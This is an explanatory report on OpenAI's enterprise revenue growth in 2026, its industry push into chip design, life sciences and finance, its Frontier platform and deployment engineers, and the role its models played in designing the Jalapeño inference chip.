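# OpenAI's products for chip design, life sciences and finance, and its enterprise revenue growth in 2026

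## What did OpenAI's finance chief say in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, spoke at Goldman Sachs's annual technology conference. She said that OpenAI was focusing on industries including chip design, life sciences and financial services, and that its revenue from enterprise customers had grown 32% between June and July.

Friar has been OpenAI's finance chief since 2024, and the company announced her appointment in June of that year, according to TelecomTalk. She was previously chief executive of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, and had earlier been finance chief of the payments company Square. Before that she ran technology equity research at Goldman Sachs, which hosted the conference, according to the bank's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on the race to build artificial general intelligence*.

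### How OpenAI earns its money

On the day of the talk, OpenAI also published *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post by its finance chief (Friar, 2026). Friar wrote that the company reaches more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses, and described several sources of income. Advertising supports free access to ChatGPT, individuals who want more pay for a subscription, and organisations buy accounts for their staff. Developers, whose software sends requests to OpenAI's models through a programming interface (an API), pay by the token. A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one, that the industry uses to measure and usually price the use of a model.

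Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and six months later they were bringing in close to $1 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. That is about 2.5% of the $40 billion a year that the same article gives for the whole company.

Both of those dollar amounts are run rates, or annualized revenue, meaning the revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. For example, a company that takes in $3.33 billion in July has a run rate of about $40 billion, regardless of what it earned in other months. The measure suits a fast-growing company because its total for the past twelve months would be far below its current annual rate of sales. But a run rate assumes that revenue will stay at the same level for a year.

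Enterprise revenue is what OpenAI earns from organisations and developers rather than individual subscribers, though exactly where the company draws the line is less clear. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* put enterprise at more than 40% of revenue. As signs of momentum, the company cited the 15 billion tokens a minute passing through its API and demand from customers including the insurer State Farm and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. These examples suggest a broad category that includes both a bank's staff accounts and a start-up's API bill. But a self-employed engineer who pays for an individual plan and uses it for work could fall on either side, and Friar expects the boundary between consumer and enterprise to blur.

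Much of what enterprise customers now buy is the work of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. A coding agent, for example, can open a program's files, change the code and run the tests, whereas a chatbot suggests a fix. OpenAI sells businesses a coding agent, Codex, and a more general one, ChatGPT Work. Agents process a lot of text. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, by June 2026 Codex was producing 64% of enterprise customers' combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. The heaviest-using tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. If a customer pays by the token, its bill can therefore rise steeply even when it adds no users.

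### What Friar said, and what Reuters added

The fullest account of the talk, Reuters's *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* (Hu, 2026), describes the three industries as examples of sectors on which OpenAI is focusing, so the list may not be complete. To show what the models can do in chip design, Friar said that OpenAI had used them in developing Jalapeño, its first custom chip, and had reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, within nine months.

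OpenAI had recently cut the price of Luna, its lower-cost model, by 80%, and Friar said the cut had helped raise usage roughly tenfold. She compared Luna with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, and buyers commonly assume that such models cost less than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, its closest American rival. Friar disputed this for customers who rent GLM through a cloud provider: "on a cloud layer, we are cheaper". Her comparison does not cover companies that run GLM on machines they already own.

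The finance chief also said that Codex had 25 million users. Enterprise revenue rose 32% from June to July, while OpenAI's overall annualized revenue rose 20%. By the middle of the year, enterprise and consumer revenue were roughly equal, which OpenAI had not expected until the end of the year.

Hu also wrote that OpenAI is experimenting with charging for business outcomes instead of use, without attributing the claim to anyone. It very probably comes from Friar, because it directly follows a sentence about the talk, but Hu doesn't quote Friar on this or give an example of such a contract. The explanation of OpenAI's motives is more clearly Hu's own. Hu wrote that the turn to particular industries and the aggressive pricing reflect competition from Chinese open-weight models and from Anthropic, at a time when customers want measurable returns.

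Friar's own remarks support the part about customers. In August she told shareholders, according to The Next Web, that enterprise buyers had gone from "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI bills without much regard to results, to watching what each unit of intelligence costs them. Her decision to single out a Chinese competitor by name also fits the pricing explanation. Competition is a reasonable guess at why OpenAI chose these industries, but this talk alone doesn't show that it was the reason.

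According to the headline, OpenAI offers AI for chip design, but the article describes a sector the company is focusing on and a chip it developed for itself.

The financial news site Wallstreetcn published a second account, in Chinese. *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, by 杨, relies on a report by the American broadcaster CNBC. It gives the same two growth rates as the Reuters story, 32% and 20%, which makes them the best-attested part of the talk. It adds that Friar called the enterprise business very strong and said consumer revenue was also growing at a decent pace. Neither 杨 nor Friar's post of the same day mentions the three industries, so Hu is the only source for what Friar said about them. There is no particular reason to doubt Hu's account, but it lacks Friar's exact words and any qualification she attached to them.

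Friar almost certainly spoke on Tuesday 8 September, although Hu's article, datelined that day, says "Monday". Monday 7 September was the Labor Day holiday in the United States, and the conference had not begun. Goldman Sachs scheduled it for Tuesday 8 to Friday 11 September at the Palace hotel in San Francisco. Friar's post is dated 8 September, and the file name of the Reuters photograph gives a time of 00:43 UTC on 9 September, which was late Tuesday afternoon in California.

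### What OpenAI was selling on that day

Hu names no product for any of the three industries. The reported remarks do not make clear whether Friar meant by a focus on these industries that OpenAI has a finished product to sell there, has hired a sales team, or intends to do either.

Finance is the clearest case. Puresource News reported in June 2026, some three months before the conference, that OpenAI had released Codex plug-ins for equity investing and investment banking. Plug-ins are add-ons that fit the agent to a particular kind of work. OpenAI also had customers in the industry, including the conference's host, Goldman Sachs, which it had listed among its new customers in April. OpenAI reported that 21% of active users at the heaviest-using firms used plug-ins weekly, compared with 9% at typical firms, but these figures cover all industries and all plug-ins, so they don't show how many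 bankers used the finance ones.

The only chip design example in either account is Jalapeño, a chip for OpenAI's own use. Friar wrote that the company planned to begin installing it by the end of the year, alongside processors from Nvidia, AMD and others. The chip is some evidence that OpenAI's engineers found the models useful, but outside chip companies could buy only the same general models and agents as every other customer.

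Friar gave the life sciences even less attention. The closest example in her post is a customer story from Boston Children's Hospital, where AI-assisted research helped specialists reach more than 40 diagnoses in previously unsolved rare-disease cases. Hospital diagnosis differs from a drug company's work, and the post does not link the story to any product made for that industry. Friar named no chip-design or life-science product in her post or reported remarks, though OpenAI may have had one on 8 September. A product that OpenAI announced later in the autumn cannot count as something she was already selling.

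### Why the figures come out in pieces

OpenAI is privately owned and does not have to publish its accounts, whereas publicly traded American companies must file theirs every quarter and have them audited every year. In an interview at the end of April 2026, Friar responded to reports of missed internal targets by saying the company felt it was beating its plan "at the highest level". The company declined to disclose revenue numbers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026).

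Instead, the public learns partly from occasions that the company chooses, such as the Goldman conference. At the same event a year earlier, Friar gave a forecast in dollars, telling Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI CFO* (2025) that she expected revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, up from about $4 billion in 2024. The growth figures in both 2026 accounts are percentages, with no dollar amount for enterprise revenue in June or July.

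Other figures come from meetings that were meant to be private, and the 32% had already come out this way. Friar gave it to shareholders on Friday 14 August, and The Next Web learned of the meeting from an attendee. Its article gave the figure as "business customers up 32%", which a reader could easily take for a count of customers. Only the September accounts make clear that the figure refers to revenue.

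Second-hand reports use different baselines for the growth in OpenAI's revenue run rate. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), the August rate was roughly double that at the end of 2025, while The Next Web says it was roughly double that of a year earlier. The first claim is easier to believe because OpenAI was on course for $13 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. Its run rate is unlikely to have reached $20 billion by that August, though it could have done so by December.

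At a staff meeting at the end of July, Friar told employees that the month's annualized recurring revenue had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. Quartz (2026) reported this from CNBC, whose journalists had seen a partial transcript. Taken literally, this would be unimpressive, since a figure scaled up to twelve months will nearly always be larger than three months of actual sales. She may have meant that OpenAI added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter, which would be remarkable. The published fragment is too short to show which she meant.

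Three weeks after the conference, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion and that its enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. Mills cited unnamed sources familiar with the company's finances.

OpenAI has good reason to want its growth known, because it raises money from private investors and has been preparing to sell shares to the public. At the August meeting, executives told shareholders that they could not discuss the timing of a listing because of a confidential filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which lets the regulator's staff review a draft prospectus before investors see it. Within a week, Friar had told employees that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. A prospectus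 would give outsiders audited accounts they could use to check the percentages. By 4 December, however, OpenAI had no current plan to list, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026).

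## Why does OpenAI build products for particular industries?

According to Hu's account of the Goldman conference, OpenAI is turning to particular industries because businesses increasingly want AI systems tailored to specific tasks. The other reason is that a general model's price comes under pressure once customers can get something similar elsewhere. An industry product is a model, agent or service adapted to one industry's tools, data and tasks.

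### The commercial argument

A bank that uses an OpenAI model to summarise contracts can switch to a rival's with a fairly small software change, so if the rival's model does the job equally well, OpenAI has to come close to its price. Open-weight models push prices down further, because any cloud company with the hardware can offer the same model, and those that didn't train it have no training costs to recover. OpenAI can cut its own prices, as it did with Luna, but it would earn more from products that customers can't compare so easily.

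Models still differ on the hardest tasks, so this reasoning applies best to routine work. According to 赵, in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*, Friar said in a podcast interview on 10 September that intelligence was becoming a commodity. She was discussing which human skills would stay scarce, and chose judgement; she was not conceding that one company's model is as good as another's. OpenAI came closer to the point in its sales material, writing in *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) that the factor limiting what businesses gain from AI "isn't model intelligence" but the way they build and run agents. Liang (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers*, similarly concluded that the industry's next round of competition may depend less on smarter systems than on whether businesses can use them at scale.

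If so, customers should pay more for the tools, access and support that let a capable model produce finished work. A chip engineer, for example, needs an agent that can operate licensed design software, read the company's earlier designs and run the company's required checks on each result, as well as someone to call when the agent fails. To replace OpenAI, a competitor with equally good models would still need the software licences, the customer's permission to use its data, and fresh approval from the people who sign off designs. The seller can then base its price on the value of the work rather than the number of tokens.

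But most of these assets would not belong to OpenAI. Customers still own their data, and a software supplier can also license its tools to Anthropic. OpenAI's advantage would mainly be that its system was already installed, which matters a good deal in a bank or drug company where every replacement needs a long review.

### How OpenAI adapts its models

A developer can adapt a general model to an industry in several ways. The deepest change is to train the model further on examples from that industry, which alters its parameters. The developer can also leave the parameters alone and connect the model to specialist software and data. Experts can build tests from real tasks to find out whether the system is good enough. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the developer may give access only to customers it has vetted. The developer can also send engineers to build the system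 inside the customer's organisation.

OpenAI does much of this through Frontier, its platform for building and managing agents, introduced on 5 February (OpenAI, 2026). Frontier connects a company's data warehouses, customer records and internal applications, so agents can use the same information as employees. The agents can work with files, run code and use other software. Managers can see which agents are doing well through built-in evaluation tools, and each agent has its own identity and permissions, which limit what it can see and do.

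In one of OpenAI's examples, a company's engineers spent nearly half their time working out why hardware tests had failed. Agents gathered the simulation logs, internal documents and code for each failure and proposed the most likely cause. OpenAI says this cut the search from about four hours to a few minutes. It doesn't name the customer or say how often the proposed cause was right, and an engineer who follows a wrong diagnosis may lose more time than the agents saved.

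Frontier is a general platform rather than an industry product. State Farm and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, both among its first adopters, got the same platform. Customers adapt it through what they connect to it. OpenAI had a commercial reason for this design. In April, Dresser (2026), then its revenue chief, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that companies were tired of "AI point solutions", meaning separate tools for separate jobs that don't work together, and wanted one layer across the whole business.

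Selling one product to bankers and another to biologists is compatible with that approach if the products are additions to a shared platform, as the finance plug-ins for Codex are, but conflicts with it if each industry gets a system of its own. Dresser's post may also no longer describe the sales plan, because OpenAI had a new revenue chief, Dali Rajic, by mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*).

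Frontier therefore supplies the connections and the means of testing, and OpenAI also offers engineers to help. Frontier's permissions control what an agent may do inside a company, not who may buy a model. OpenAI limited Frontier to a few customers at launch but promised broader availability within months, so this looks like an ordinary gradual release.

OpenAI's description of Frontier doesn't mention a model trained for a single industry, but customer work does affect training. In *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's in-house team of embedded engineers, described a project in Japan in which a customer was moving old applications to newer technology and the model kept making simple mistakes. In such a case, Jarvis said, the engineers tell the researchers which kind of task is going wrong, such as translating the old programming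 language COBOL into Java, and ask for more training data of that kind. The improvement then goes into a model that every customer can use.

### Engineers and consultants

OpenAI calls its embedded staff forward deployed engineers. They spend about half their time at the customer's site, or closer to 80% in Japan and the United Arab Emirates. According to Ojstersek, the in-house team grew from two people in 2025 to about 140 by August 2026. Jarvis wants to keep it fairly small and focus it on learning what customers need.

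Most of the growth is supposed to happen in a separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI majority-owns and controls. OpenAI announced it on 11 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It started with more than $4 billion and a partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by the private-equity firm TPG. It immediately agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope (Axios, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, 2026).

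A typical job begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and the engineers choose a few workflows, and the engineers then build, test and install systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and controls. The investors can also refer customers to the Deployment Company. OpenAI says that the investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. For example, a private-equity firm that has invested in the Deployment Company can recommend it to a manufacturer the firm owns, and would profit from both investments if the work succeeded.

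The best-documented result comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank. Its risk team had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined the project and suggested a design in which some agents check others' output. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, which relays a report by The Wall Street Journal. This is decent evidence that an OpenAI engineer working with a customer can improve a system that the customer already had the models to build. But the figure comes from an executive at BBVA, which is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, and there is no account of how the bank measured accuracy. A credit officer would also still need to check the tool's work, since it was wrong one time in five.

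OpenAI also relies on consultants. Under the partnerships it announced in February, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) help executives decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini do some of this too, and connect Frontier to the customer's systems. All four are setting up dedicated teams, whose members OpenAI will certify. OpenAI later added a wider partner programme with $150 million of funding and a target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. It wants these partners partly for their "deep industry expertise", which suggests that much of the specialist knowledge in its industry work will come from other firms.

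### Why these three industries?

Friar did not explain the choice of chip design, life sciences and finance in any reported remark, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most obvious is that all three employ expensive experts. On the September podcast, Friar said customers now reason that if an engineer earns $250,000 a year and a $12,000 tool yields the output of three engineers, the tool is worth buying. The threefold gain is an illustration, and the tool would pay for itself if it made that engineer only about 5% more productive. For an employee who costs $50,000, the gain would have to be 24%.

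It also helps if someone can easily check the work, which varies by industry. Chip designers can test a circuit in simulation and reject many faulty designs before anyone pays to manufacture them. In finance, a bank can compare a credit model with the outcomes of past loans, and an analyst can trace a figure to a company's accounts, but an investment recommendation may take years to prove right or wrong. Drug discovery is even harder to check, because a promising molecule has to go through laboratory experiments and then trials in people. OpenAI's Frontier product page lists a bank's back-office work and regulatory work that supports drug approvals, both of which are relatively easy to check.

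OpenAI is probably also drawn to these industries' budgets, since chip companies, drug companies and banks already spend heavily on research, data and software. OpenAI has said that "new economic models will emerge" as AI becomes established in research-heavy fields, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the closest it has come to stating a reason, and it fits chips and drugs better than finance. The same article reports that more than half of chief executives see little benefit from AI in their workforce so far, so companies with large budgets may still not buy.

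OpenAI may have chosen these industries because it already had customers in them. Thermo Fisher adopted Frontier early, BBVA tested Frontier's approach before launch, and the hardware-testing example shows that OpenAI had experience with engineering customers. Goldman Sachs and BBVA are also partners in the Deployment Company. But OpenAI's product page also gives examples from energy, manufacturing and communications, and a similar argument could be made for any of those industries.

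### Objections to the strategy

A company that keeps improving its general models may make its specialised ones obsolete. If OpenAI trained a model to read financial filings in the spring, a general model released in the autumn might read them better, and the company would have gained little from the extra training it paid for. This is more likely because OpenAI uses what it learns from individual customers to improve the model that everyone uses.

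OpenAI's answer is to build systems that improve when the general model does. It says the Deployment Company's engineers can design for capabilities that are still coming, so customers benefit as new models arrive. This works for products made up mainly of connections, permissions and tests, because OpenAI can reuse them with a new model. The argument is weaker for specialised training. General agents may also eventually learn to make the connections themselves, in which case OpenAI's rivals could make them just as cheaply.

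Software suppliers are another difficulty, because they already hold much of the customer's data and employees already work in their programs. A few months before OpenAI released Frontier, Microsoft released Agent 365, a similar platform that integrates with Word and Excel, according to *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake have all announced partnerships with OpenAI, but they have little reason to let it take over their customer relationships. In a February briefing on The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* page, Martin Peers wrote that OpenAI seemed to be trying to put at least some such firms out of business. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked why a company would tie its workflow software to the supplier of its language model when models change so quickly,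 and preferred a neutral control system.

OpenAI replies that Frontier uses open standards and works with the applications, data and agents that customers already have, including agents from other vendors. In chip design, the name of its product GPT-Synopsys includes that of a software supplier. Openness addresses the buyer's worry but weakens the commercial argument, because a customer who can easily bring in another company's agent can also replace OpenAI's. Friar expects conventional software firms to be reduced to providing a layer that controls data and permissions, with customers building what they want on top. If that happens, the software firms will still hold the part of an industry product that is hardest to copy.

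The third objection is that service work grows slowly. Jarvis told The Wall Street Journal that a customer usually gets one to five engineers for months or years. Even if all of the Deployment Company's roughly 200 people were engineers, they could serve only 40 to 200 customers at once, and OpenAI says it has 2.5 million business customers. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner added that AI laboratories lack the access to boards and senior executives that a large reorganisation needs. OpenAI responded that it regularly discusses AI strategy with boards.

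OpenAI's answer to the slow pace is that it can reuse what it learns. It says the Deployment Company will "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take them to other organisations. Its job advertisements describe the same plan. *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare* says the company uses work with healthcare customers to define repeatable system designs, tests and connections, and *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes turning what customers need into "durable products". Consultants are supposed to supply the rest of the labour. Channel Dive reported that an OpenAI executive called partners "the multipliers" when the company launched its partner programme.

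The plan is sensible, and it would explain why Jarvis wants the in-house team to stay small. Its success depends on how much customers in the same industry have in common. Two drug companies preparing applications for the same regulator may need nearly the same system, but banks that have built up different software over decades may not. Job advertisements and launch announcements show what OpenAI intends. Evidence that the tenth bank took far fewer engineer-months than the first would be better, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison in any of these documents. Anthropic and Google are also hiring deployment engineers, so the method is not exclusive to OpenAI.

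### Brockman's memo on revenue

In a memo to staff on 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replaced user numbers with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's guiding measure for choosing between projects. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes the memo, which Bloomberg obtained. The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below target. Brockman linked the change to the scrutiny that comes with being a public company.

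凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) explains time-discounted revenue as expected future revenue converted into its value today. The usual method is to divide the revenue expected in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is an annual discount rate. At a rate of 20%, $100 million arriving in six months is worth about $91 million today, while the same amount arriving in two years is worth about $69 million. The published passages give no rate, so we don't know how strongly OpenAI prefers early revenue. But Brockman told staff that most projects should aim at a horizon such as six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

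Industry products benefit from OpenAI no longer using user numbers as its main measure. Chip designers are few compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so a product for them could add little to that total, but it could bring in a lot of revenue per person. The preference for early revenue favours products that OpenAI can sell quickly to existing customers, such as a finance plug-in, over a system that a drug company would need years to validate. In the memo, Brockman made an exception for long-term investments such as AI drug development, which he said OpenAI would keep making. The exception suggests that such work would be hard to justify on the new measure alone.

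The memo is also relevant to the worry that general models will absorb specialised ones. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Brockman as writing that frontier reasoning models should remain "the most important foundation of two-year revenue". By this account, industry products are mainly a way to earn more from the general models, and a team that wanted scarce computing power to train a separate model for one industry would have to show that the model would pay for itself.

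Brockman connected revenue with efficiency, arguing that computing power saved in one place can earn money in another. But revenue leaves out costs, so it could make work that needs many people look better than it is. If OpenAI includes the Deployment Company's sales in its own, its revenue would include the fees a bank pays for an engineer to work there for a year, without subtracting the engineer's salary.

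## How much of its own chip did OpenAI's models design?

Jalapeño, the chip Friar cited as an example at the Goldman conference, is designed for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. OpenAI unveiled it with the chip company Broadcom on 24 June 2026. OpenAI says its models redesigned some of the chip's arithmetic circuits, helped engineers try out and check designs faster, and wrote software for the finished chip. In its June and August announcements, OpenAI did not credit the models with the chip's architecture, and Broadcom did much of the work of preparing the design for manufacturing.

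### The stages of chip design

Chip design begins with the architecture, when engineers decide what work the chip has to do and how to divide it among computing units, memory and the connections between them. In a podcast on Metacast, chip builders describe this as a stage of documents, spreadsheets and conversation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of memory to shorten the distance data travels. In June, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware team, said his team had worked out the architecture with OpenAI's researchers, and he did not mention AI when describing that work.

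Logic designers then write the circuit as register-transfer-level code, or RTL. This code describes which values the circuit holds in small stores called registers at each tick of its clock, and what it computes as those values pass from one register to the next. A designer might specify, for example, that a multiplier takes in two numbers on one tick and delivers their product two ticks later. The models' best-documented contribution to Jalapeño came at this stage. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from an industry conference in August, says OpenAI used an internal model together with XLS, a language for describing hardware. The team was still making major changes on the day it froze the RTL.

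Engineers verify a chip's code while it is being written, using simulations and mathematical proofs to look for errors, because nobody can rewire a chip after it is made. AI shortened the "design, measurement, and verification loops", according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The post doesn't explain whether the models wrote tests, read error reports or did something else, which a chip company would need to know before giving them the same job.

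In physical design, engineers turn the RTL into a layout. Synthesis software first translates the code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. Other programs place the cells and run wires between them, and engineers adjust the result until every signal arrives on time. They judge the layout by its power, performance and area (PPA). Improving one of these usually worsens another, since a faster circuit tends to need more area or power.

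Much of Broadcom's contribution was in physical design. In the June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Broadcom with "silicon implementation" and networking, and a third company, Celestica, with boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design. The boundary between OpenAI's work and Broadcom's is not sharp, because OpenAI also has its own physical design engineers, as its job advertisement *Physical Design Engineer* shows. Tom's Hardware thought the chip, seen in a photograph of the wafer, resembled other accelerators that Broadcom had helped to build, but called this speculation. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements describes using its models for layout.

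When the first chips come back from the factory after tape-out, engineers power them up, look for faults and get software running, a stage called bring-up. OpenAI says its earlier models helped with this and its latest ones are helping to program the chip. Much of the programming consists of writing kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, AI-generated kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. This is OpenAI's most direct comparison between its models and people, but it concerns software. Kernels are easier to work on than circuits because engineers can run them on the chip immediately and replace them at any time.

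On three open-weight models, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per watt at peak from its chip as from Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, confirmed the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied the numbers. They thought Nvidia's newer Rubin chip would be a fairer comparison.

### The circuits that the models changed

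In June, OpenAI said only that its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* noted that the companies had not disclosed which engineering tasks those were. OpenAI published a fuller account of the circuits on 18 November, and a week later Leiphone's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* described the results in detail.

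The work began in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and spread to two parts of the chip, the vector unit and the matrix unit. The vector unit applies the same operation to many numbers at once. It adds, multiplies, converts between number formats and computes special functions. The matrix unit multiplies grids of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. It does this with dot products, multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results.

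The models tried different logic for the same calculation, moved work between clock cycles, let several operations share hardware, and cut the data that a circuit has to store between steps. Leiphone uses a dot product of 16 pairs to show how much the arrangement matters. Adding the 16 products one after another takes a chain of 15 additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, still takes 15 additions, but the circuit finishes in four layers because the additions in each layer run in parallel. By rewriting the RTL, a model can change both the logic and where the registers go. Synthesis software can simplify the logic between registers, but it has much less freedom to rearrange a calculation once a designer has fixed the registers' positions.

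One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less standard-cell area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15%, with no change in timing. OpenAI's team estimates that its models' proposed changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit.

Those percentages apply to the logic in two units. The chip also needs memory, wiring and connections to other chips, so the saving across the whole chip is smaller. For example, if the standard cells of the vector unit had originally covered 10% of the chip and those of the matrix unit 30%, the models would have saved about 4% of its total area. That would still be useful, because Shan and colleagues describe the main piece of silicon as about as large as the manufacturing equipment can print at once. The designers could therefore add computing power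 only by shrinking something else, and OpenAI says the smaller circuits let it do so.

The figure for the vector unit is less certain than the one for the matrix unit. In August, Shan and colleagues at OpenAI reported an 8% reduction in the vector unit, but OpenAI gave 13% in November. Both accounts and ServeTheHome report a 10% reduction in the matrix unit. OpenAI may have counted more circuits the second time, or measured them against a different starting design. Until it explains the difference, 8% to 13% is a reasonable range for the vector unit.

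ServeTheHome also reported a 56% gain over a human baseline on a circuit that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format. It did not specify what had improved, so the figure can't be assumed to be a reduction in area. One guess is that it measures area multiplied by delay, which would be 57.5% lower for a circuit with 15% less area and half the delay.

A more important uncertainty is how good the circuits were before the models changed them. Brockman said that the models started from components "that humans have already optimized". Shan and colleagues wrote that the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the "initial blocks", a term that could describe anything from a first draft to a polished design. A 10% saving would be impressive on a polished circuit, but a good engineer might find much of that saving in an ordinary second pass over a first draft. According to Leiphone,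 OpenAI has not published the detailed circuits from before and after the changes, so outside engineers cannot judge how good the originals were.

Accounts also differ on which models did the work. Shan and colleagues wrote that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol had helped design the chip, but OpenAI released that model in 2026, after the first tape-out. It could have contributed to a later revision or to the software. OpenAI says that earlier generations helped with the design and the latest ones with the programming, which fits the dates better. The area savings therefore come from models well behind those OpenAI was selling when Friar spoke. Its newer models could probably do more, but Jalapeño's first version does not show how much.

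### How engineers check a redesigned circuit

A redesigned circuit has to produce the right answers at the right time. If a multiplier that took two clock ticks now takes one, but the surrounding circuit still reads the result on the second tick, it may miss the product or read the next one. Removing a register can cause a subtler fault. If the register held results while the next part of the chip was too busy to accept them, the new version passes every test until the chip gets busy, then loses data.

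If a model leaves the registers in place, engineers can compare the old and new logic between each pair of registers. If it moves them, engineers need sequential equivalence checking, according to Leiphone. They start both versions of the circuit from a valid reset state, match the states of one to those of the other, and try to prove that every permitted sequence of inputs produces acceptable behaviour. The proof can become too large for the software to finish, leaving engineers no wiser about whether the circuit is correct.

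OpenAI has confirmed that, in its later work with AMD, it used specialist software to check that each change preserved a circuit's behaviour. For Jalapeño, the better evidence that the redesign worked comes from the manufactured chips. Leiphone reports that OpenAI validated the redesigned multiplier in them, and a chip with a faulty multiplier could hardly have run large language models correctly. In the SemiAnalysis tests, Jalapeño scored about the same as Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that its arithmetic was sound.

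The silicon provides less evidence about the size of the savings. OpenAI measured the multiplier's area after synthesis, before the cells were placed and connected. Two operations that share one adder need fewer cells, for example, but they may also need longer wires and extra circuits to strengthen the signal. The final layout could therefore have lost some of the 10% and 13% savings.

### Nine months or sixteen?

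In the summary of its June announcement, OpenAI said that Jalapeño had gone "from design to production" in nine months, but the text below correctly described the period as "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out". Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the chips arriving late in the year. In August OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place during 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

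The phrase "initial design" also leaves the starting point unclear, because it could include the architecture. At the August conference, OpenAI described the nine months as running from the first RTL to tape-out, and its timeline put the architecture concept earlier, in late 2024. Shan and colleagues counted about 16 months from when OpenAI first hired the team in mid-2024. They date the tape-out to November 2025, which would put the first RTL around February 2025.

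| What is counted | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figure | First RTL, about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Shan and colleagues' figure | First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | About 16 months |
| Whole project to first use | First hiring, mid-2024 | First installation, planned for the end of 2026 | About 30 months |

These figures are compatible, and a company planning its own chip would care about all of them. Ben Lorica, a podcast host, mentioned a 19-month figure alongside the other two when he interviewed Ho in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026).

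By August, according to Shan and colleagues, a revised version of Jalapeño with roughly 25% better performance per watt was already at the factory. Revisions after a first tape-out are normal in chip development, but neither the nine-month nor the 16-month figure includes the time this one took.

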